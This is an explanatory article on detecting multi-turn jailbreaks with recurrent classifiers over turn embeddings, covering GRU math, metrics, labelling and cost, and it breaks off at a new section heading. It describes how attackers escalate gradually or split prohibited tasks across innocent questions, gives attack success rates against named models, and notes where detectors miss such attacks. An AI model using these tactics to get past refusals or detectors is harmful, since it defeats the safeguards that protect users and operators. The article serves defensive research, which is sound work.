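# Detecting multi-turn jailbreaks with recurrent models over turn embeddings

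## What a conversation-level jailbreak detector does

A conversation-level jailbreak detector is a classifier that scores a chat with a language model during the chat and raises an alarm when the messages together point to misuse. It runs alongside the model that answers the user (the assistant model) without changing it. Developers train assistant models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets past this training and draws out the prohibited output. A multi-turn jailbreak does this over several turns (a turn is one message from either side), and no single message has to look harmful.

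### Why a filter for single messages misses the attack

Attackers often escalate gradually, starting with a harmless subject and asking each time for slightly more than the last answer gave. They also split a prohibited task into questions that each have an innocent use, or repeat a refused request under a new pretext such as fiction or research. Many attacks combine these methods.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) gives a sanitised example of the splitting kind. A user asks a series of narrow technical questions. Each answer is acceptable by itself, but anyone who has them all can combine them into a prohibited procedure.

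Suppose a filter scores every message between 0 and 1 and blocks at 0.5, and the user's six questions score between 0.1 and 0.3. All six pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would stop this user, but it would also block every student or technician who asks one such question for an ordinary reason. Follow-up messages are even harder to score, because a request to expand on the second point of the last answer doesn't name its topic, and a filter that receives only that sentence lacks the context needed to score it.

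Mishra and colleagues define this by three conditions: the conversation as a whole violates the policy, no turn scored on its own reaches the per-turn threshold, and some score that also takes in the earlier turns reaches its own threshold. The last condition limits what any detector can do, because reading more of the transcript will not help if even the full transcript gives no sign of the aim. The assistant model's replies can matter as much as the user's messages. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecGuard* that a request and its reply may each be weak evidence in isolation, and that the violation shows only when one combines the aim set up earlier, the follow-up and the help the assistant model gave.

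How often do such attacks work? Two researchers at Cisco Systems, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations against 15 closed models, meaning models whose developers do not release the weights. They also sent each model 2,006 single-message attacks. In the results, which they published in May 2026, the multi-turn success rate ran from 7.89% to 88.30%. A selection:

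| Model | Single-message attacks that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Of the 15 models, only Amazon's three Nova models (the third is Nova Lite) were more vulnerable to single-message attacks than to multi-turn ones, as SC Media noted. The gap between the columns does not cleanly measure what extra turns add, because the single-message and multi-turn tests used different attacks. Conley and Chang present the comparison as descriptive, not causal. They tested base models without the system prompts and content filters of finished products, using attacks that Cisco's team had picked partly for being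 hard. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often attackers succeed against deployed services, but they do show that refusal training alone fails to stop many multi-turn attacks.

Cisco concludes from the study that protection has to move outside the model, to measures such as guardrails and monitoring. Cisco sells such a product, though the conclusion doesn't depend on whose guardrail one buys. Chang made a weaker claim in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, saying that guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, and that the base model sets the floor.

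### Four ways to use the history

The detector that needs the least compute reads only the latest message and is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how much this reduces detection on transcripts in which a user splits a harmful job for a tool-using agent into several requests. They used the same language model as the monitor throughout, at thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of harmless transcripts. The monitor caught 78.4% of the attacks when it received only the agent's current message, and 94.3% when it received the whole conversation so far but still judged only the agent's current action.

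Adding history thus removed almost three quarters of the misses. The monitor still reached 78.4% without history, probably because it read the agent's side of the conversation, where the harmful step eventually has to appear. A filter that reads only user messages has less evidence. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) tested such a filter on attacks that spread enciphered instructions over several user messages. It was also more accurate with the accumulated user messages than with the current one alone.

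A sliding window gives the classifier only the last few turns, say five. This bounds the compute per call and lets the classifier interpret follow-ups that refer to recent turns. It can't see anything earlier, so the method depends on the turns that reveal a jailbreak being close enough together to fit in one window.

Transcript concatenation avoids this by giving the classifier the whole conversation as one text at every turn, but long conversations then take much more computation. Most current language models are Transformers, which compare every token (a word or piece of a word) with the other tokens in the input, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 24 turns of 256 tokens make a text of 6,144 tokens and require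 about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer of the network, compared with about 1.6 million when the turns are processed separately. The difference grows if the system reprocesses the whole conversation at every new turn, though caching earlier computation can avoid much of that extra work.

More text does not guarantee better detection. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on the same conversations, using first the whole transcript and then only the last five turns. Three models did better with the last five turns, and the fourth did equally well with both. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which the surrounding harmless turns weaken a harmful signal. That explanation is plausible, but the test cannot settle it because the median harmless conversation had only four turns, so for most of the harmless examples both versions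 were the same text.

The remaining option is to keep a state, which is a compact record of the conversation that the detector updates after each turn. At the next turn, the detector needs only this record and the new message. The record can be built without a neural network. SpecGuard tracks its current position in a set of hand-written rules about which events may follow which. The detector of Mishra and colleagues tracks several signals, including how far the conversation has drifted from its opening subject and whether refusals are becoming less frequent. In a recurrent detector, the record is a list of numbers that the network has learned to update.

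### Encoders, embeddings and recurrent networks

A neural network calculates with numbers, so an encoder first converts each message into a list of numbers of fixed length, called the turn embedding. In the detector of Hu and colleagues, the list has 768 entries, whether the message is two words or two paragraphs long. A person cannot interpret any single entry, but the distance between whole embeddings is meaningful because the encoder is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Further training can adapt the embeddings to the task. Qiu and Li, for example, train their encoder on pairs of labelled texts until harmful ones lie near each other and away from harmless ones.

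A recurrent network then takes the embeddings in order. At each turn it applies the same calculation to two inputs, the new embedding and its own output from the turn before. That output is the hidden state. Writing eₜ for the embedding of turn t and hₜ for the hidden state after it, the rule is

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, eₜ),

where training fixes the function f. A final classifier turns the hidden state into a risk score.

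A toy version with single numbers in place of lists shows why this helps. Let eₜ be a suspicion score for the message alone, and let the rule be hₜ = 0.8 × hₜ₋₁ + eₜ, starting from zero. Four messages that score 0.2 each produce the states 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59. An alarm set at 0.5 goes off at turn four, although no single message scored above 0.2. The same alarm would falsely flag a nurse who asks four ordinary questions about drug doses that score 0.2 each. A real detector uses long lists of numbers partly for this reason. It can distinguish four mildly sensitive questions on scattered subjects from four that fit together, if it learned the difference from its training examples.

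DeepContext, which Albrethsen and colleagues built at the company Highflame, follows this design. Its encoder is a fine-tuned version of BERT, an older and fairly small language model. Its recurrent part is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network in which learned gates decide how much of the state to keep or replace. The state always has 2,048 entries, so each turn takes the same amount of computation however long the conversation runs. But the network must discard information as it goes, before it is clear what will matter later. Hu and colleagues instead keep the embeddings of up to 24 turns and use a small Transformer to compare them all. This takes more computation as the conversation grows, but it does not force early turns through a single summary.

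### The task in formal terms

Whatever the architecture, the task has the same form. Let a conversation be a sequence of turns x₁, x₂, and so on, and let the prefix Cₜ be everything up to and including turn t. Let y be 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for a harmless conversation (datasets differ on whether a failed attempt counts as a jailbreak). In the notation of Hu and colleagues, slightly simplified, the detector estimates for every prefix

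pₜ = Pr(y = 1 | Cₜ),

and flags the conversation at the first turn where pₜ reaches a threshold τ. If the score never gets there, the turn of detection is infinity. The detector may use only the prefix. A score that draws on later turns may be useful for auditing logs, but it cannot stop anything.

Li and colleagues distinguish the prefix that ends with the user's latest message from the one that also contains the assistant model's reply. Scoring before the reply lets the operator block a request before the assistant model starts to answer it. Scoring after the reply gives the detector more evidence, but the operator must hold the reply back until the score is ready. SpecGuard takes the second approach because each of its rules can trigger only once the assistant model has given some substantive help.

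The threshold applies at every turn, so longer conversations have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless turn has an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless conversation of 20 turns has an 18% chance of triggering at least one alarm. False alarms therefore need to be counted per conversation as well as per message.

### Measuring a detector

Take an invented test with 100 jailbreaks and 900 harmless conversations:

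| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of jailbreaks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, 45 of 900, or 0.05. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 of 125, or 0.64. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

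F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.71.

Precision and F1 depend on how common jailbreaks are in the test data. If one conversation in a thousand is a jailbreak, the same detector flags 80 jailbreaks and 4,995 harmless conversations out of 100,000. Recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged, but precision drops below 2% and F1 falls to 0.03. Jailbreaks are much rarer in real use than in benchmarks, so a detector with a high benchmark F1 can still raise many false alarms in deployment. Pramod and colleagues reject F1 for this reason and report recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%, though even that limit is high for a busy service.

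All four measures change with the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate over all thresholds. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use, it can make a large practical difference look small. In the comparison by Pramod and colleagues, using the full history instead of only the current message raised AUROC only from 0.904 to 0.952, but it cut the share of attacks missed at the permitted false-positive rate from 21.6% to 5.7%.

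Mean turns to detection measures how early a detector raises the alarm, which the metrics above do not. It is the average turn of the first flag over the jailbreaks that the detector catches. Because it leaves out the attacks that the detector misses, a better detector can have a higher mean, which looks worse. Suppose there are ten jailbreaks. Detector A catches three of them, at turns 1, 2 and 3, for a mean of 2. Detector B catches the same three at the same turns and five more at turn 6, for a mean of 4.5. B has the higher mean even though it does at least as well as A on every attack.

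In tests by Albrethsen and colleagues, the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B had the lowest mean number of turns to detection of the ten systems, 3.12 against 4.24 for DeepContext. But its recall was 0.36, against 0.83 for DeepContext, so it caught about 76 of the 210 jailbreaks while DeepContext caught about 174. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute the low mean to Qwen3Guard catching mainly the obvious attacks, which are detectable early. A fairer comparison would use only the attacks that both systems catch, or plot the share of all attacks caught by each turn, which keeps misses in the count. It would also have to define a turn, since counting only user messages gives roughly half the number that counting both sides does.

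A detector can also flag an attack early by luck. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each harmful transcript between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the job, then checked whether the first flag fell inside it. Most of their monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the split-up attacks, but placed the first flag inside the stretch in only 14% to 50% of them. Nearly all of this gap came from flags that were too early. Many of those fell on preparatory steps, where a warning may still be useful. But in one of the 21 they inspected, the conversation so far contained nothing harmful, and the usual scoring counts that flag as a timely detection.

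## How a recurrent detector computes its score

DeepContext scores each new user message in four steps. An encoder converts the message into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. A GRU combines the embedding with its state from the previous turn. A projection layer maps the new state to a longer vector, and a classifier takes that vector and the embedding as input and outputs a risk between 0 and 1. Albrethsen and colleagues published the equations and most of the layer sizes in February 2026, enough to follow the calculation by hand and estimate how much compute it needs.

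### From tokens to one embedding

BERT returns a separate vector for every token, each adjusted to the words around it, so the detector has to combine them into one vector for the message. The simplest method is to average them, but in a long message, a single telling phrase has very little effect on the average.

DeepContext uses a weighted average instead. The method comes from a family of single-message detectors that Datta and Rajasekar described in *JavelinGuard* (2025), before both of them worked on DeepContext. Encoders like BERT put a special marker in front of every text, and the marker's vector can serve as a summary of the whole. The detector compares this summary with each token's vector to get a score sᵢ for token i, then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1:

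aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)].

The embedding is the sum of the token vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In a message of 100 tokens, a plain average gives every token 1% of the weight. If one token scores 3 points higher than the other 99, which all have the same score, the formula gives it 17%. Training determines which tokens score highly. One of the JavelinGuard designs learns separate weights for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are commands that an attacker plants in otherwise ordinary text. Albrethsen and colleagues call this method "task attention", and they place the GRU on top of an encoder already trained with it.

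Some evidence suggests that attention pooling helps. On JavelinBench, a set of 3,927 prompts that Datta and Rajasekar built, a classifier using a plain average reached 88.9% accuracy, and one using attention pooling on the same encoder reached 94.5%. But the second classifier also had more layers after the pooling and a different loss function, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the pooling. On another test set, the plain average did better by only four prompts out of 125.

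### What the two gates do

The GRU applies four equations at every turn. With eₜ for the embedding and hₜ for the state after turn t, they are

zₜ = σ(W₁eₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁),

rₜ = σ(W₂eₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂),

cₜ = tanh(W₃eₜ + U₃(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b₃),

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ cₜ.

The W and U terms are matrices, the b terms are vectors, and all of them stay fixed after training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

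In the last line, the update gate zₜ sets how far each entry of the state moves towards its value in the candidate state cₜ. An entry keeps its old value if its gate is 0 and takes the candidate value if its gate is 1. The network applies the reset gate rₜ earlier, when it computes the candidate. If rₜ is 0 for some entry, the network leaves out that entry's old value and computes the candidate from the new message and what remains of the state.

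The DeepContext paper describes the update gate zₜ as the share of old context that the network carries forward, but in the paper's equation that share is 1 − zₜ. A high gate value therefore means that the network keeps less of the old context, the opposite of what the description implies. Either convention gives an equally capable network.

DeepContext stacks three such layers. In a standard stack, the bottom layer takes the embedding as input, each layer above takes the state of the one below, and every layer keeps its own state of 2,048 numbers. The system would then carry 6,144 numbers from turn to turn, or about 12 kilobytes per conversation at two bytes each.

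### A toy GRU worked by hand

The following is a toy, with single numbers in place of vectors and gates that never change. Set the update gate to 0.5, the reset gate to 1, the input weight to 1 and the recurrent weight to 0.8, with no bias. Start the state at 0 and let every message have an embedding of 0.3. The four equations reduce to

hₜ = 0.5 × hₜ₋₁ + 0.5 × tanh(0.3 + 0.8 × hₜ₋₁).

At turn 1 the candidate is tanh(0.3) = 0.291, and half of that is 0.146. At turn 2 the candidate is tanh(0.3 + 0.8 × 0.146) = 0.394, so the state is half of 0.146 plus half of 0.394, or 0.270. The rest follow in the same way:

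| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.146 | 0.270 | 0.372 | 0.454 | 0.517 | 0.565 | 0.601 |

The state crosses the alarm threshold of 0.6 at turn 7, although the seventh message is identical to the first. It rises by less each turn because tanh flattens out, and it would eventually settle near 0.69. With an embedding of 0.2 instead of 0.3, it would settle near 0.58, and the alarm would never go off.

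If the fifth message is small talk, with an embedding of 0, the state drops from 0.454 to 0.401. If the update gate had been 0.1 instead of 0.5, the state would have fallen only to 0.443. With the update gate still at 0.5 but the reset gate at 0, the state would have halved to 0.227.

A real GRU recomputes both gates for each message from that message and the current state, so it can learn to hold its state through small talk and clear it when the user moves on to something new. A fixed rule can't do this because it fades the past at the same rate whatever the user writes. Whether a trained GRU behaves this way depends on the examples it learned from.

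### Why the current embedding bypasses the state

After the GRU, DeepContext forms what Albrethsen and colleagues call the risk vector,

Rₜ = [φ(hₜ); eₜ],

where φ is the linear projection and the semicolon means that the system places the two vectors end to end. The current embedding thus reaches the classifier twice, once mixed into the state and once untouched. The classifier is a multilayer perceptron, a stack of ordinary network layers without memory, 4,096 units wide. Its output goes through σ to become the risk score.

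The toy GRU's first state is half of a number below 1, so it stays below 0.5. Without the bypass, even a first message that openly asks for something prohibited would not reach the alarm threshold of 0.6. Albrethsen and colleagues worry about a similar problem in the real network, where a state that changes slowly enough to accumulate weak evidence may respond too weakly to strong evidence. The bypass lets the classifier react to a blatant message at once and use the state to detect attacks that build up slowly.

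The bypass isn't strictly necessary, because a GRU could learn to open its update gate fully for blatant messages and pass the signal on through its state. Albrethsen and colleagues point to good results on a benchmark of single messages, but they report no results for DeepContext without the bypass, so its contribution is unknown. The bypass could also do some harm. If the latest message alone is enough to identify most of the attacks in the training data, the network can reduce its errors through the bypass and learn little about using the state.

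### What the detector loses by skipping the replies

The DeepContext paper defines a conversation as user messages and assistant replies, but the encoder step it describes converts only the user messages. If the assistant refuses every request in one conversation and answers the same requests in another, a detector that encodes only the user messages must give both conversations the same score. That may be acceptable for detecting attempted attacks, but the detector can't distinguish a failed attack from one that is succeeding.

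Follow-ups that refer to earlier turns are harder to score. If a user writes "now do the same for the other one", the state may carry over the subject from the user's earlier messages. But the detector doesn't encode the assistant model's replies, so the state can't contain anything the assistant model brought up. If an attacker builds on the assistant model's suggestions, the detector misses much of the evidence.

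*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much replies can matter. Its defence asks a language model to judge the user's message, the history and the reply separately, then combines the judgments by formula. One automated multi-turn attack on Llama-3-8B succeeded in 1.59% of attempts against the full system and 17.07% without the judgment of replies. The replies evidently contained information that the other two judgments missed, though a GRU might gain less from them than this system did.

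Skipping the replies does save work, because they are often much longer than the questions.

### GRU or LSTM

The best-known alternative to the GRU is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It keeps a second vector, the memory cell mₜ, and updates it by

mₜ = fₜ ⊙ mₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ cₜ,

where the forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old cell survives and the input gate iₜ sets how much of the candidate goes in. A third gate controls what the cell passes on as the hidden state. The GRU merges the first two gates into one, so that the shares of old and new always add up to 1.

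Albrethsen and colleagues chose the GRU because it needs less computation, which they call essential for staying under 20 milliseconds per turn. The published sizes allow a check. A standard GRU layer has three pairs of matrices, one pair for each gate and one for the candidate. Leaving out the biases, the bottom layer has

3 × (1,024 × 2,048 + 2,048 × 2,048) ≈ 18.9 million weights,

and each of the two layers above has

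3 × (2,048 × 2,048 + 2,048 × 2,048) ≈ 25.2 million,

which makes about 69 million in all. An LSTM of the same size has four pairs of matrices per layer and so about 92 million weights, a third more.

An LSTM does a third more multiplications than a GRU, but the encoder does far more than either. The DeepContext paper doesn't give the encoder's size, though most of the JavelinGuard models have around 400 million weights. The encoder also applies its weights to every token of the message, while the GRU runs once per message. For a 50-token message, the encoder performs on the order of 20 billion multiplications, so an LSTM's extra 23 million would add about 0.1%. The time may depend more on how fast the chip can load the weights from memory than on the multiplications. Even then, an LSTM would add only about 5% to the weights loaded, or roughly one millisecond to the 19 that DeepContext takes.

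The GRU needs less compute, as Albrethsen and colleagues claim, but the saving is too small to settle which to use, and the latency figures also support this. Datta and Rajasekar measured between 19 and 39 milliseconds per prompt on most of their test sets for their two best attention-pooling models, which have no recurrent network. DeepContext takes 19 milliseconds on both an A100 and a T4, a far weaker chip, which suggests that fixed overheads take up most of the time.

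A better reason to choose between an LSTM and a GRU would be what each can store. An LSTM can keep an old value in full and add to it, so an entry of its memory cell can work as a counter. Each entry of a GRU's state is a weighted average of its old value and a number between −1 and 1, so it can never leave that range. A counter might help detect risk that builds up over dozens of turns, but it might also climb during a long harmless conversation. Only an experiment could show whether it helps overall, and Albrethsen and colleagues report none with an LSTM.

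### Cost per new turn

The real saving comes from carrying a state at all. Suppose every message has 100 tokens. The table compares how many pairs of tokens each layer of a Transformer must compare when the 20th and 40th messages arrive:

| Method | 20th message | 40th message |
|---|---|---|
| Carried state | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sliding window of 5 messages | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Whole conversation, with earlier work cached | 200,000 | 400,000 |
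| Whole conversation, recomputed | 4,000,000 | 16,000,000 |

Caching slows the growth, but the cache itself grows with the conversation, and the operator must keep one in memory for every open chat. If the transcript includes the assistant model's replies, as it normally does for guard models, the figures in the last two rows are even larger.

These counts leave out the work of passing each token through all the model's weights, which matters more than the history in short conversations. A guard model with 12 billion weights does about 30 times as much of this work per token as an encoder with 400 million.

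The latencies that Albrethsen and colleagues published therefore reflect model size more than scaling. DeepContext averaged 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 43 for Llama Guard 4 and 125 for Granite Guardian 3.3, on conversations that mostly had fewer than ten turns. Elsewhere, the same paper gives 1,430 milliseconds for Granite Guardian without explaining the difference. It doesn't plot latency against conversation length, so the argument that computation per turn stays constant rests on the network's structure. The argument is strong because nothing in the GRU's equations grows with t.

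### A state that predicts the next reply

Another way to build the state is to train it on how conversations unfold. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, borrowed the idea from control theory, in which engineers describe a machine by a state that changes with each input. Here the user's message is the input and the assistant model's reply is the output. With uₖ for the embedding of the k-th message and zₖ now standing for the embedding of the reply, they train two networks,

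xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) and zₖ ≈ g(xₖ, uₖ),

so that the predicted reply embeddings come as close as possible to the real ones. The state x has 768 entries and starts at zero.

Once trained, f takes only the user's messages as input. The state partly makes up for the missing replies because it has to encode what the assistant model would probably have answered. But it encodes a typical answer, which doesn't help when the actual one was unusual. The training replies all came from GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models have long since replaced.

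The function f is a recurrent network without gates, a small perceptron that rewrites the entire state at every turn. Its published dimensions imply about 1.4 million weights, roughly a fiftieth as many as DeepContext's GRU. Its hidden layers are 512 units wide, so any information kept from earlier turns must pass through 512 numbers at each update. To preserve an old entry in the state, the network must learn to copy it, because it has no gate to close as a GRU does.

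A second perceptron, the safety predictor, takes as input the state before the turn and the new message. It estimates the probability that a language-model judge would give the turn each score from 1 to 5, then subtracts the probability of the most likely safe score from the probability of the unsafe score. If the difference plus a margin η is zero or more, the system filters the message out. For example, if the unsafe score has a probability of 0.35 and the most likely safe score has a probability of 0.30, the difference is 0.05 and the system filters the message out, even though the estimated probability of harm is well below one half.

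Hu, Robey and Liu call their method a neural barrier function, after the control theory term for a function that marks the border of a safe region the system must not leave. Their method counts a state as safe only if the predictor's output stays negative for the worst message that could plausibly come next, and they prove that under certain conditions a conversation that starts safe will remain so. This theorem motivates the design but doesn't guarantee anything about a deployed chatbot. It applies to the learned model of the conversation, and the practical version of its conditions assumes that the attack messages seen in training are the worst possible ones. In use, the system also checks only the message that arrived, instead of searching for the worst one that could come next.

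The experiments are more informative. These are the results for Llama-3-8B under three automated multi-turn attacks, with the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in the last row:

| | No filter | Margin 0 | Margin 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack succeeded | 42.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Crescendo succeeded | 45.0% | 36.0% | 18.0% |
| Opposite-day succeeded | 40.5% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
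| MMLU accuracy | 66.00% | 64.52% | 46.65% |

The filter stops many attacks, but it is very sensitive to the margin. Raising the margin by 0.001, on a scale from −1 to 1, lowered MMLU accuracy by almost 18 points because the filter began to remove ordinary exam questions. The scores evidently cluster just below zero. In a worked example in the paper, two messages that passed scored −0.0010 and −0.0011, and the one the filter removed scored 0.0002. An operator would have to set such a threshold to the fourth decimal place and recheck it whenever the traffic changed.

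How much the state contributes also remains an open question. The ablations in the main text vary the loss functions, the encoder and the number of final turns that the training treats as already unsafe, but none removes the state. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a rival defence, uses this detector as a baseline and describes it as the closest published trajectory-aware defence with released code, so other groups can test the detector without the state.

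There are few other recurrent designs. In June 2025, Datta and Rajasekar listed Mamba, a newer kind of network that also carries a fixed-size state, as a direction for future work, and DeepContext then used a GRU. *Surviving the Unseen* (2026) tracks the probability that a conversation gets through turn t without a violation. In discrete time, this is a recurrence whose state is a single number. Each turn multiplies the previous probability by one minus the risk of a violation at that turn. After ten turns with a 5% risk each, the probability is about 60%.

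### Accumulating risk by a hand-written rule

A developer can also write the update rule directly and leave only the judging of messages to a trained model. Kulkarni and Namer (2025), in *Temporal Context Awareness*, do this in one line:

Rₜ = αRₜ₋₁ + βIₜ + γPₜ.

Iₜ is a language model's risk rating for the current exchange, and Pₜ adds points for warning signs such as a sudden change of language or subject. The system warns the user when R reaches 1.65 and blocks at 2.475.

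Kulkarni and Namer don't state the three weights, but 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 reproduce their worked example. The first exchange has a rating of 4 and 0.6 points for warning signs, so its score is 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.12, which leads to a warning. The second has a rating of 5 and the same 0.6 points. Its score also includes 0.3 times the first score, so it is 0.3 × 2.12 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 3.256, which leads to a block.

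With these weights, only 2.7% of an exchange's contribution remains three turns later. If a user's messages all get the same rating, the score can never rise more than 43% above its first value. For a steady rating of 3 without warning signs, the score starts at 1.5, rises to 1.95 and then 2.09, and levels off at 2.14. The system warns this user from the second turn onwards but never blocks them.

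A larger α would lengthen the memory for harmless users as well as attackers, because the formula has no gate to distinguish them. Kulkarni and Namer report that errors of 10–15% in the weights and thresholds are enough to cause missed attacks or too many false alarms. Their published evidence is mainly the worked example, so it provides little information about detection rates. An advantage of the rule is that anyone can recompute a score and see which term caused it, which isn't possible with a GRU's 2,048 numbers.

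Ma and colleagues use a more elaborate formula in THRD. A language model rates the current message from 1 to 5, and the system adds a term for the history. This term combines two judgments from the previous turn: whether the conversation appeared malicious and whether the last reply might have helped an attacker. The history counts in full when the current message scores 1, by half when it scores 3 and not at all when it scores 5, because a message with that score is strong enough evidence by itself. If the total hasn't fallen over three turns in a row, the system adds a penalty. It refuses when the result is above 3.5, and after one refusal it refuses everything else in that conversation.

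The exact formula made little difference. Ma and colleagues tried seven versions against an attack called Tempest, and fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded under each. Removing the module that judges the history had a much larger effect. Against X-Teaming, the attack they used in the test with and without replies, it raised the success rate from 1.59% to 26.07%. Removing the rating of the current message instead raised the rate to 25.37%. With no defence, 86.7% of attempts succeeded, so either module still stops many attacks without the other. The history module uses transcript concatenation, rereading the whole conversation with a language model at every turn. THRD takes 15 seconds per turn on one of the tested models and 22 on the other, and most of that time is spent rereading.

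The permanent refusal is harder to assess. Without it, 5.15% of the X-Teaming attempts succeeded, so it stops attackers who rephrase and try again. But a single false alarm also locks a harmless user out for the rest of the conversation. Ma and colleagues measured false refusals on single prompts, where a lockout can't happen. A GRU's state can come back down if later messages are harmless, which lets a harmless user continue after a false alarm but also lets an attacker try again.

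Ma and colleagues concede that adding up scores, rather than learning from sequences, may fail against attacks that spread their intent over much longer conversations. Their experiments barely test this, because the X-Teaming conversations had at most seven turns and THRD caught nearly all of them within three.

*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticises THRD and Temporal Context Awareness for reducing a conversation to a single score. This objection is strongest when the system keeps only that score between turns. Suppose one user has asked about locks and another about medicines, and both have a score of 1.4. If both then ask the same question about doses, Kulkarni and Namer's formula adds the same history term for each. THRD can distinguish the two conversations because it rereads the transcript. A GRU can distinguish them without rereading if its state still holds the subject of the earlier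 messages.

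## Labelled conversations and training

A GRU learns from labelled conversations, so what it flags depends on what the labels mean. Some datasets count every malicious attempt as a jailbreak, including those the assistant model refused. Others count only conversations in which the assistant model produced prohibited output. A few recent datasets mark the earliest turn at which the reply would give the user enough to cause harm.

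### Four ways to label the same conversation

An example conversation has eight user messages, each followed by a reply. Messages 1 to 3 are ordinary questions about a technical subject. In message 4 the user asks for something prohibited, and the assistant model refuses. The user then asks narrower questions, and reply 6 supplies the last piece of information needed to cause the harm. In message 7 the user asks for all the pieces in one document, and the reply is openly harmful. Message 8 is a thank-you. The table shows the label of each prefix, which includes the reply to its last message.

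| Labelling rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation label, copied to every prefix | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The user has made a malicious attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| This reply enables the harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| The assistant model has given an openly harmful reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

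The harm-enabling labels stop at 6 because a detector that withholds reply 6 ends the conversation there.

If the assistant model had refused everything from message 4 on, the attempt labels would be the same, but the last two rows would contain only zeros. Attempt labels therefore suit a detector such as DeepContext, which encodes only the user messages. They also suit an operator who wants to find suspicious users. An operator who only wants to stop harmful output has little reason to interrupt a user the assistant model is already refusing.

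*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule in the last row and calls the first openly harmful reply the compliance point. Three classifiers judge every reply, and the compliance point is the earliest turn at which at least two find the reply harmful. The training label is the share of classifiers that flagged the reply, so a disputed reply gets 0.33 or 0.67 instead of 0 or 1. The rule may place the harm too late in a conversation like the one above, where reply 6 is dangerous only in combination with earlier answers.

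Many corpora have only one label per conversation. The easy way to train a detector that scores every turn is to copy this label to every prefix, including the harmless early ones. Suppose the same opening question begins 30 attacks and 70 harmless conversations in the training set. After copying, 30 of these 100 identical inputs have the label 1, and the score that minimises the usual training loss is 0.30. This is the correct probability that a conversation in the training set with this opening will become an attack, but it is far too high for real use, where attacks are much rarer.

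The problem gets worse if the harmless examples cover different subjects from the attacks. People who generate attacks usually start from a list of harmful aims. An opening question about network security may then appear almost only in attacks, and the detector learns to flag the subject at the first message.

Labelling each turn separately avoids this only if the annotator judges the prefix without knowing how the conversation ends. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) presents 2,177 dialogues in which people marked every message for attack intent and rated its severity from 0 to 10. Unlike a detector, the annotators knew the attacker's objective from the outset, so they may have marked innocent-looking openings as malicious.

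For *TRACE*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each prefix from 1 (harmless) to 5 (openly harmful), so a conversation with eight user messages provided eight training examples. The early prefixes of an attack can therefore get a 1. However, the detector also learns the annotating model's mistakes.

### TurnGate and the turn that enables harm

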